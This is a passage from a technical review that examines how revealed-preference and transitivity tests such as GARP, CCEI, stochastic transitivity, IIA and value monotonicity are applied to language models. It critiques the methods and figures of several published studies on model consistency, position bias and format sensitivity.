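Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reported that OpenAI's o1-mini made much less consistent choices when its instructions gave it a specialist role. Wen ran the two-good budget task 100 times for each role. The average CCEI was 0.127 for a biotechnology expert and 0.298 for an economist, while agents without a specialism scored 0.916 in one batch and 0.850 in another. Wen attributes this to specialists pursuing the goals of their field, such as safety, at the expense of overall consistency.

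These numbers are hard to believe. A CCEI of 0.127 requires a cycle of purchases in which every basket would have cost about an eighth as much at the prices of another round in the cycle. The biotechnology expert would have had to buy goods repeatedly at very unfavorable prices, which an ordinary concern for safety wouldn't explain. An error in reading or scoring the answers seems at least as likely. The comparison figures are odd too. Wen credits GPT-3.5 with a CCEI of 0.873, citing Chen and colleagues, but their own figures for the original format are all above 0.99. The plain agents committed 99 GARP violations in one batch and 70 in the other, compared with 88 for the biotechnology expert, so the specialist was no worse by that measure.

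Wang and colleagues gave four models roles that varied by occupation, gender, age, education and ethnicity, and found no significant effect on consistency in any model. But the same roles often changed what the models chose in bargaining and sharing games. We would expect this pattern if a role changes a model's preferences without making them contradictory. Wen's model, o1-mini, may react differently, but Wen's result is weak evidence that roles make models inconsistent until someone reproduces it.

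### Moral questions as budgets

A budget can also limit answers to moral questions. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five moral claims. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and another was that some risk to a few people is acceptable if it saves many lives. In each of 161 rounds, a model picked one of 100 sets of five answers. A linear constraint, like a budget line, determined which sets were offered. Depending on the round, agreeing more with the first claim could require agreeing either less or more with the second.

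None of the models met GARP exactly. Seror expected this, because the 100 options might leave out the answer a consistent model would choose. He therefore compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven models, including at least one from each provider, were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers. Seror concludes that these models behave as if they had approximately stable moral preferences.

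The result is real but modest. Seven of the 39 models reached that standard, whereas about two would have done so by luck if all had answered at random. Thirty missed even the looser standard of beating 90% of random choosers. The seven include Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models available, and exclude many stronger ones, so the test doesn't simply measure capability. Seror also estimated each model's ideal answers, and for the seven they lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. A model that always picked the option nearest the middle of the scale would produce similar results, and a utility function that peaks at 2.5 would rationalize its choices.

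### Fixed rules that pass

The same problem is worse in the budget studies, because a chooser who always spends half her money on each good gets a perfect score. She also passes the check on whether demand falls as prices rise, since she buys less of a good whenever its price goes up. Her correlation on that check would be −1, which is closer to GPT-3.5's figures than to people's averages of −0.67 to −0.83.

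GPT-3.5 probably followed a slightly different rule. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to its choices which rank bundles by

w × x^ρ + (1 − w) × y^ρ

where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. The number w is the weight on one of them, and ρ describes how readily the chooser swaps one for the other. At ρ = 1 and equal weights she buys only the cheaper good, and as ρ approaches 0 she moves towards spending equal amounts on both. People's estimates varied a lot between domains, with w between 0.51 and 0.74 and ρ between 0.33 and 0.98. For GPT-3.5, w was between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four.

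With both numbers at 0.5, the model is in effect maximizing √x + √y. Let a point buy r units of the first good or s units of the second. At the best choice, one more point adds the same utility on either good, so r/√x = s/√y. Since x is r times the points spent on the first good, and y is s times the points spent on the second, this simplifies to

points on first good ÷ points on second good = r ÷ s.

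If a point buys 3 units of meat or 2 of tomatoes, GPT-3.5 should put 60 points on meat and 40 on tomatoes. It could get this split by scaling the two numbers in the question to add up to 100. Such a rule would explain why it traded meat against tomatoes on the same terms as its own income against a stranger's, though the fitted values don't prove that it used one.

It is unclear whether a rule like that counts as a preference. People use rules too. Three of the Berkeley participants kept ten tokens in each account and put the rest in the cheaper one. In the Dutch study, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may be consistent because they adopt a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, in which case their choices may not reveal their true preferences. The difference may not matter if the person always follows the rule, but what the rule responds to matters to someone delegating to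 a model. Unlike a rule based on the numbers on the page, a rule based on payoffs still works when a shop changes its price labels.

A model can contradict itself if it always divides its 100 points in proportion to the two numbers printed in the question. Suppose that in one round the numbers are how many units a point buys, 1 of A or 0.5 of B. The model puts 67 points on A and 33 on B, and gets 67 units of A and 17 of B. In another round the numbers are prices, 0.8 points for a unit of A and 2.4 for a unit of B. The model puts 25 points on A and 75 on B, and gets 31 units of each. The choices contradict each other because in each round the model could have bought the other round's basket with points left over. The first basket would have cost 93 points in the second round, and the second would have cost 94 in the first.

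Chen and colleagues scored each price format separately, so a model that chose consistently within each format but contradicted itself between them would get a perfect 1 in both. The contradiction appears only when the tester pools the two formats and runs one GARP test on all the answers. Andrews recommends this kind of pooling for different wordings of a problem, and it works just as well for different ways of quoting prices, different orders of the goods, and different answer formats, such as choosing from a list or answering freely.

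Changing something that should affect the choice is just as useful. At Berkeley, some participants knew that one account had a two-thirds chance of paying out. A person with logarithmic utility would spend two-thirds of her budget on that account, but half on each if the chances were equal. A model that splits its budget evenly in both cases is ignoring the odds, even though its CCEI is 1.

### Adding goods and budgets

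Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that with a fixed number of budgets, adding goods eventually makes GARP so easy to satisfy that almost any way of spending the money passes. Andrews is therefore only half right to suggest that the test Chen and colleagues ran, with only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, may be more demanding in richer settings.

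In the simplest example, which has two budgets, 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP with two goods and 95% do with three. In simulations based on grocery prices in Denver, more than 90% of random choosers pass a test with 10 budgets and nine goods. Using 50 budgets helps, but 95% still pass when there are 20 goods. Even with the budgets from the Dutch study, where nearly every random chooser fails when there are two goods, 60% would pass with 20.

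A contradiction requires at least one basket to be affordable in a round when prices were higher on average. Such a basket has to lean towards the goods that were cheaper in that round. Random spending often leans that way by accident when there are two goods, but rarely when there are 20.

A third good is still worth including, because a two-good test can't check transitivity separately. With two goods, any inconsistency appears as a direct contradiction between two purchases. With three or more, someone's choices can reveal that she prefers one basket to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, without any two of those choices directly contradicting each other. Three or four goods and several dozen budgets therefore look like a better design than a simulated supermarket.

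A tester who needs many goods can sort them into groups and require consistency within each group as well as overall. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with 24 goods and 10 budgets, nearly every random chooser passes the ordinary test, but at most 7% pass when the goods are sorted into six groups of four. However, grouping assumes that preferences within one group don't depend on the amounts bought from other groups, which may not be true of a sensible shopper. If tea and milk are in different groups, her choice between black and green tea may still depend on how much milk she is buying.

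More budgets take more of a person's time and patience, and the Berkeley sessions lasted about an hour and a half. With a model, more budgets require only computation, and the total number of answers need not rise. Chen and colleagues collected 2,500 answers per domain by running the same format 100 times. A tester who used 50 budgets, two price quotes, two orders of the goods and ten repetitions would need only 2,000. For a fair comparison with human scores from 25 budgets, the tester can also compute the CCEI on random sets of 25 answers.

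Each extra good also adds arithmetic. Seror offered ready-made options because models often made simple calculation errors when they had to satisfy a constraint themselves. Stronger models make fewer such errors, but a tester should still record every answer that breaks the budget. Otherwise a low score could reflect either conflicting preferences or arithmetic errors.

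## Repeated choices between pairs: transitivity, added options and noise

The most direct way to test transitivity is to offer options two at a time. But people and language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a tester has to repeat each question and decide what counts as a preference when the answers vary. Psychologists argued about how to do this for decades before anyone ran such tests on a language model.

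In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment with five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble had a chance 1/24 higher and a prize 25 cents lower than the one before, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. Someone who ignores the small differences in chance between neighbours, as the freight model ignored one-point differences in damage, prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but may still prefer the fifth to the first. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a participant chose it more than half the time, and by that definition he found cycles.

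Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that majority choices can form a cycle even when the chooser's ranking is transitive on every occasion. In their example, a student offers his adviser two places to meet, 30 times for each pair. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, so she has a transitive ranking every day, but the ranking changes because she teaches in three different buildings. From nearest to farthest, the order is centre, library, coffee shop from the first building; library, coffee shop, centre from the second; and coffee shop, centre, library from the third.

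Another adviser picks the centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices fit a single ranking, but he can't be following a transitive ranking on every occasion. If he were, he would rank the library above the centre 10% of the time and the coffee shop above the library 10% of the time, so he would rank the centre above the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

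### Three tests for choices that vary

P(A,B) is the share of times a chooser picks A over B. Researchers use three main tests of transitivity on these shares.

- Triangle inequalities: P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) is at most 1, for any three options in any order. Everyone who draws a transitive ranking on each occasion and follows it satisfies this.
- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, so is P(A,C).
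- Strong stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

The first two rows below are the two advisers.

| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Triangle | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | fail | pass | fail |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | pass | pass | fail |
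| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | pass | pass | pass |

Anyone who passes the strong test also passes the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

The strong test fits a chooser that has a fixed utility for each option, plus random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. P(A,B) then depends only on the gap between A's utility and B's, and grows with it. If A's utility is above B's and B's is above C's, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so P(A,C) must be at least as large as both P(A,B) and P(B,C).

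Sensible people can fail the strong test when their noise doesn't have this form. Suppose someone can't decide between holidays in Rome and Oslo, and picks each half the time. She would always take Rome with free breakfast over Rome without it. The strong test then requires her to choose Rome with breakfast over Oslo every time, but the breakfast probably raises her chance of choosing Rome only from 50% to 51%. Her utilities for the two Rome holidays rise and fall together, so the noise isn't independent.

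Simply counting cycles can mislead, as Regenwetter and colleagues show. Suppose a chooser faces 102 options numbered 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, she has one three-option cycle, but if she prefers 0 to 101, she has 100. In both cases, changing a single answer would make her choices transitive.

### How many human cycles are real

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to Tversky's data and to many later studies of people and animals. They found violations no more often than the roughly 5% expected from the statistical test by chance. According to *Risky decision making*, several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment also failed to reproduce his pattern.

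That didn't settle the matter. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and find many individuals who violate weak transitivity in predictable ways. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking for every choice. The first adviser did not fit that assumption, because she kept one ranking all day.

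The best evidence that some cycles in human choices are real comes from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), which uses response times. People decide slowly when two options are nearly tied, which is also when noise is most likely to change the choice. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain a cycle made up entirely of fast decisions. In two existing datasets, 54% and 90% of the weak-transitivity violations consisted only of fast decisions. A stricter method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, also found genuine cycles. The most common ones occurred when people made a series of small trade-offs but reversed their preference when they saw the whole difference at once.

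When a tester can read a language model's scores for the two answers, the gap between the scores shows directly how close the choice was, so the tester doesn't need to time its responses.

### Ten versions of Llama

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Tversky's gambles and two similar sets. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were chat or "instruct" versions, trained further to answer users. The researchers wrote each question in six formats, such as "7/24" or "29.17%", and ran it in both orders with ten random seeds. They collected 60,000 choices, each limited to one token.

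They tested weak transitivity and the triangle inequalities separately for every combination of model, gamble set and format, 600 tests in all. They counted a test as a failure if the answers were more than about three times as probable under an account that allows any choice probabilities as under the condition being tested. There were 11 failures, ten on the triangle inequalities and one on weak transitivity. All came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format with a dollar sign and a percentage.

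The low failure rate doesn't show that the models compared the gambles, because a model that ignored them could also pass. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before testing, so a model that always took the first gamble would be recorded as choosing each gamble in a pair exactly 50% of the time. Shares of 50% pass all three tests, but they are well within the limits of the triangle inequalities and exactly on the boundary for weak transitivity. Such a model should therefore produce strong support for the triangle inequalities and an unclear result on weak transitivity. The base models' results did consistently favour the triangle inequalities over weak transitivity, which is consistent with ignoring the gambles but doesn't prove it.

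A power calculation based on random choosers would miss this, as it can with budgets. Song and colleagues note that only 12% of all possible sets of choice shares for five options satisfy weak transitivity, and 5% satisfy the triangle inequalities, so a chooser with random shares would usually fail.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster dealt with position bias before testing anything else. They asked twelve models, none in reasoning mode, to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (the spread of returns) between 10% and 55%. Seven models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the researchers could read their exact scores for "A" and "B". The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For most of these, the researchers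 had to estimate the probability of each answer by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

They showed every pair twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. Let the gap be the score of the first option minus the score of the second. Then

preference = ½ × (gap in the original order − gap in the swapped order).

Suppose portfolio X leads by 1.5 points when it comes first, and portfolio Y leads by 0.5 when Y comes first. The model's preference for X is the average of X's two leads, 1.5 and −0.5, which is 0.5. Averaging cancels the remaining 1.0, which is a bonus for whichever portfolio comes first. Every pair needs its own swapped version because the bonus varies between menus. On one sample of menus, Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.30 points on average, and on another it favoured the second by 0.97.

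The researchers computed six indices, each from 0 to 1.

| Index | What it checks | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much probability falls on the permitted letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Dominance | Whether a portfolio with more return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Whether a portfolio that improves step by step overtakes a fixed one along the way | 1.000 |
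| Transitivity | Whether the preferences among three portfolios avoid a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| IIA | Whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a worse third one joins the menu | 0.122–0.920 |

All twelve models got full marks on dominance and continuity, so these two tests can't rank them.

The transitivity index tests weak stochastic transitivity with position bias removed. It counts only trios in which the model chooses A over B and B over C, so random choices would score about 0.5. Buchanan and Foster's discussion gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Some of Haiku's cycles may come from sampling, since the researchers estimated its preferences from 25 answers per menu. Sampling can't explain the open-weight models' cycles, because the researchers read those models' exact scores. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.957, which means its choices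 formed a cycle in about one of every 23 trios counted.

Position bias sometimes determined which of two different portfolios a model chose, according to the appendix of Buchanan and Foster's paper. This contradicts their argument that the bias is economically harmless because models show it only between identical portfolios, where either answer gives the same result. The seven open-weight models never picked the same slot in both orders in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other, but they did so in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good. These figures support the conjecture that order matters most when a choice is close.

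The reflexivity index is a poor guide to how often position decides a model's choice. Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on the index and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, the highest of the twelve models. Yet position decided only 4% of Gemma 4's choices between return and risk, compared with 14% of Llama's.

When Buchanan and Foster told four small open-weight models to explain themselves before choosing, the average position bonus grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 points. The models also became more responsive to the portfolios, which offset only part of the increase. The test did not include models trained to reason, which may behave differently.

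### What the score for added options measures

Independence of irrelevant alternatives looks like the models' worst failure, but the index mixes two things. In its simplest form it is

IIA index = 2 ÷ (1 + the factor by which the odds changed).

The index can give a much better score to a model that changes its favourite than to one that keeps it. Suppose a model favours X over Y by 10,000 to 1, and adding a third portfolio reduces this to 1,000 to 1. The odds changed by a factor of ten, so the index is 0.18, although the model still picks X over Y 99.9% of the time. If another model goes from 60:40 in favour of X to 60:40 in favour of Y, its odds change by a factor of only 2.25, so its index is 0.62.

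A decisive model has extreme odds, and a small change in how it values an option moves those odds a lot. Buchanan and Foster's own estimates let us correct for this. They fit each model's choices with the utility function

utility = expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

where β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models came out averse to risk, with β varying by a factor of nearly four. The fit also gives each model a scale, which is how far the gap between its scores moves when the gap in utility grows by one. One unit of utility is worth one percentage point of expected return if the risk penalty stays fixed. The shift caused by the third portfolio, in those units, is then

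shift = ln(2 ÷ index − 1) ÷ scale.

Gemma 4 has the worst index, 0.122, and a scale of 1.482, so its shift is about 1.8 percentage points of return. Llama 3.1 8B has the best index, 0.920, but a scale of only 0.039, so its shift is about 4.1 points. By this measure, the third portfolio affected Llama more than Gemma 4, which reverses their order on the index.

This conversion is only an illustration, because the published indices are averages over many menus and an average index doesn't convert exactly into an average shift. The formula is curved, so it underestimates the average shift whenever shifts vary between menus. If Gemma 4's shifts vary much more than Llama's, the true order might not reverse.

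An experiment in the same paper separates the two effects more clearly. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same, almost neutral attitude to risk, but with scales of 1, 2 and 4. Their IIA indices were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. If the third portfolio had shifted utility equally in all three, the index would still have fallen to about 0.90 at scale 2 and 0.80 at scale 4. The rest of the drop reflects a larger shift in utility. So a low index can mean greater decisiveness, greater sensitivity to the menu, or both. A tester should report how often the favourite changes as well as the shift in utility, because someone who delegates a choice cares mainly about which option the model picks. Models acting as shopping or routing agents also react to added options.

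The index also relies on a particular kind of noise. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) cites a 1977 result by Yellott for choosers with fixed utilities and independent, identically distributed noise. With three or more options, their odds obey IIA only if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. A model that answers with one token meets this condition because its sampling rule is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to its scores. A model that reasons first is not guaranteed to meet it, so its odds between two options could change when another is added, even if its utilities stay the same.

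The odds between two options should sometimes change when others are added. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), every reply has the same probability, so the paraphrases together get 91%. A sensible chooser might first pick between the two messages and then pick a wording. Buchanan and Foster avoid most of this problem by adding a portfolio that is worse than both of the others.

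### One ranking or several

A model can choose transitively within each question format and still rank the options differently across formats. Buchanan and Foster repeated their questions to the open-weight models in a terser format, "expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%". Llama 3.1 8B was almost perfectly transitive in both formats, scoring 0.994 and 1.000, but its estimated risk aversion was 60 times lower in the terse one. The estimates imply that Llama would prefer a portfolio returning 6% with a standard deviation of 10% to one returning 10% with a standard deviation of 30% in the original wording, but would prefer the riskier portfolio in the terse wording. Answers pooled from several such wordings could form cycles like the first adviser's.

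Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that language models generally work like this, even when the wording stays the same. They gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was bigger and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

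The researchers first tested strong transitivity. For each trio of items, they measured how far P(A,C) fell short of the larger of the other two shares, and averaged the shortfalls. They compared this average with the average for simulated choosers that had a single ranking and chose based only on how far apart two items were in it. The models' average shortfall was larger in nearly every case, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

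With wording and order fixed, the excess was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Even a trivial departure becomes statistically significant with so many repetitions.

Random utility models satisfy strong transitivity if their noise is independent and identical, which Chawla and colleagues assume in their definition. They write that every random utility model satisfies it and conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices, which goes too far because models with other kinds of noise can fail the test. The traveller choosing between Rome and Oslo fails it, although she has a utility for each holiday that varies from one occasion to the next. The result does count against accounts that combine one utility function with simple noise, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted to language models.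 It doesn't show whether the choices come from several rankings or from more complicated noise, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from several rankings.

Their main evidence for several rankings is predictive. They fit a statistical model with up to five rankings. For each answer, it draws one ranking at random, and the chance of choosing A over B is then

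P(A,B) = α/2 + (1 − α) ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

where α is the chance that the language model just flips a coin. The researchers hid one pair in five during the fitting and predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases the version with several rankings predicted at least as well as a version with one. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

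The number of rankings they found is harder to trust. DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of 4.9 equally common rankings on the car dilemmas, close to the maximum of five, but in the researchers' checks on artificial data, the method became less reliable when there really were five. A mixture of rankings also doesn't explain some of the largest violations. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B exceeded the simulated shortfall by about 8 percentage points, yet the fit gave it just one ranking, so something else must have caused the excess.

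Several rankings also don't necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one because of confusion about a fact. On the car dilemmas, people's answers split into a majority ranking that protected children and pregnant women and a minority ranking that protected doctors and executives. Those answers came from many people, so the split doesn't show that any individual switched between the two rankings.

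The triangle inequalities would test the theory more directly. A chooser who draws each answer from a set of transitive rankings satisfies them, however many rankings there are and even if some answers are coin flips. If a model violates them by more than sampling error allows, with wording and order fixed, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain its choices.

### What repetition has to separate

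Suppose a model picks A over B in 50 of 100 answers. It might be choosing at random, it might always pick the option listed first, with A first in half the questions, or it might prefer A under one wording and B under another. All three can produce the same total, so asking the same question another thousand times wouldn't tell them apart.

The tester can separate the effects of position, wording and chance by varying one thing at a time and recording the answers for each combination separately. If the model always picks the first option, it chooses A every time A comes first and never when A comes second. If its choice depends on the wording, it chooses A every time in one wording and never in the other. If it chooses at random, it picks A about half the time in every combination. Averaging over the two orders is the right way to estimate what the model prefers, but the tester should still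 report the share of pairs on which the answer changed with the order, because a real user sees only one order.

The hardest case to detect is a model that switches between rankings at random while the prompt stays the same. On any one pair, this can't be distinguished from noise, so the tester needs several answers based on the same ranking. One way to get them is to ask for a complete ranking of four or five options in a single reply, and repeat this in fresh conversations. The first adviser would give three distinct rankings equally often. A chooser with one ranking and a little noise would mostly give that ranking, or versions of it with neighbouring options swapped. This method can show how many rankings a model uses, but it can't replace the test on pairs, because a written-out ranking is always transitive.

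Repetitions are most useful on close choices. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing A each time it is asked, a majority of its 25 answers will favor B about 15% of the time, and one such error is enough to create a false cycle. This almost never happens if the chance of choosing A is 95%. Buchanan and Foster recommend starting with a broad set of menus to find roughly where a model is indifferent, then asking many more questions near those points.

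## Graded comparisons: is an option chosen more often when it gets better?

To test value monotonicity, a tester improves one option step by step, keeps the alternative fixed, and checks that the model never picks the improved option less often after an improvement. A model can fail this test even if it ranks a fixed list of options without cycles.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models have coherent preferences over a wide range of outcomes, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this test to challenge that claim. They made better and worse versions of outcomes from the same list and found that models were often less likely to choose the better versions.

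### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two events each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, at temperature 1. They used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on those where the preference looked close.

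They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average, μ, with a spread of σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ converts the gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%. The choices are consistent if the fitted utilities correctly predict the model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated coin-flipper. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The paper reports that cycles occur in fewer than 1% of trios for the largest models, but its figure for GPT-4o, a log probability of −1.61, works out to at least 2%.

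These results are good evidence that the larger models weren't answering at random. The fitted utilities also barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, relabelled the options or put the questions after long programming transcripts. Other changes matter more. For example, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting in which it is deployed.

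Results can also depend on whether the model is forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had the same model compare lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on the question format. But training might also have taught the model never to rank nationalities openly. A graded question could help test whether the neutral answer reflects equal value. A model that values all lives equally should choose 11 lives in any country over 10 in any other. If it still answers "no preference", that answer isn't a sign that it values the lives equally.

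Ajayi and colleagues raise a different objection. They cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's point that utility functions are easy to fit, and argue that coherent values should also extend to new versions of the options.

### Building the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues first removed outcomes with no clear better or worse direction, such as jobs and sports results, and outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as sums of money. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified one property that made it worth choosing, then wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of the original. An audit reduced 146 of these seven-rung ladders to 100.

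The project's website, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example in which the original outcome, on rung 4, is that a human is happy for ten minutes. On rung 1 she feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on rung 7 she feels happier than ever before, again for ten minutes.

The test compared each rung with the same 30 outside statements, including "an alligator is saved from death." The model chose between the rung and the statement 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. This produced a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves for each of 16 configurations (a configuration is a model with reasoning mode either on or off). When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the human happiness ladder with the alligator statement, the ladder's win rate dropped from rung 3 to rung 4 and again from rung 6 to rung 7.

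MINT Lab describes such a drop as a preference cycle: rung 4 beats rung 3, rung 3 beats the alligator, and the alligator beats rung 4. That is true only if the win rate falls from above 50% to below it. A drop from 90% to 80% creates no cycle, but it is still hard to justify if the model always picks the higher rung when it sees both. Any transitive ranking that puts rung 4 above rung 3 also puts rung 4 above everything that rung 3 beats. Rung 4's win rate therefore can't be lower, even if, as Chawla and colleagues propose, the model switches between several rankings. Value monotonicity is also fairer to noisy choosers than strong stochastic transitivity. For example, the traveller torn between Rome and Oslo violates strong stochastic transitivity but satisfies value monotonicity.

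### Three ways to score a curve

The paper scores each curve in three main ways.

- Strict monotonicity: the win rate never falls from one rung to the next. A single drop of any size fails the curve.
- Isotonic R²: isotonic regression finds the never-falling curve closest to the seven win rates, and R² is the share of the variation between rungs that this curve explains.
- Jonckheere–Terpstra trend test: for every pair of trials on different rungs, the tester checks whether the ladder item won on the higher rung and lost on the lower one, or the reverse. The trend is significant if the balance is too lopsided to be chance.

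Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve that runs 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90. It fails strict monotonicity because of the drop from 0.50 to 0.48, yet its isotonic R² is 0.9996. But they fit both a never-falling and a never-rising curve and keep the better fit, so a model that chose the option less often at each higher rung would also score a perfect 1.

### Good at ranking, worse at trading off

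When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. Against outside statements, an average of 59.5% of the curves were strictly monotone. This average rises to 62.8% without GLM-4.5 Base, a base model that scored 10.1% and isn't included in the 97.3% figure. Isotonic R² averaged 0.932, and 77.2% of curves had a significant trend, so most curves rose overall but many dipped at some points.

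The base model's score is hard to interpret. An appendix attributes it to strong trends in the wrong direction, but also describes the trend test as detecting only rises, and that test was significant for 87.4% of the model's curves. MINT Lab treats the result as strong support for the view that base models are mixtures of many characters, but a single score that is hard to interpret is limited evidence for that view.

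Six models took the test with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Strictly monotone, off → on | Significant trend, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |

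Reasoning raised monotonicity in five of the six models, most in the GPT-5.4 family, but lowered it in GLM. The GPT-5.4 models had an output limit of 150 to 200 tokens in reasoning mode, compared with 3,000 for the other models, so it's unclear how much reasoning they could do.

Larger models didn't consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. These results are compatible with the finding of Mazeika and colleagues that utility functions fit larger models better, because a utility function can predict most choices between very different outcomes and still miss small reversals between neighbouring rungs. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

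Models scored lowest on personal freedom (38% monotone with reasoning off, 39% with it on) and religion (40% and 43%), and highest on life and species (68% and 89%). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, and argue that imprecision alone would have affected every subject equally. But life and species has four ladders, personal freedom has three, and religion has only one, so a single badly written ladder could account for the whole religion score.

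### Passing without responding

Some choosers pass the strict test without paying any attention to the rungs.

| Chooser | Win rates on rungs 1 to 7 | Strictly monotone? | Rising trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 0.5 throughout | yes | no |
| Never takes the ladder item | 0 throughout | yes | no |
| Flips a fair coin on every trial | scattered around 0.5 | almost never | no |
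| Switches once, at rung 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| Rises with one small dip | 0.10 to 0.90, as above | no | yes |

A chooser that always takes the first option has a win rate of exactly 0.5 on every rung, since the ladder item comes first in half the trials. Comparing rungs directly would reveal this bias, because the chooser would pick the better rung only half the time.

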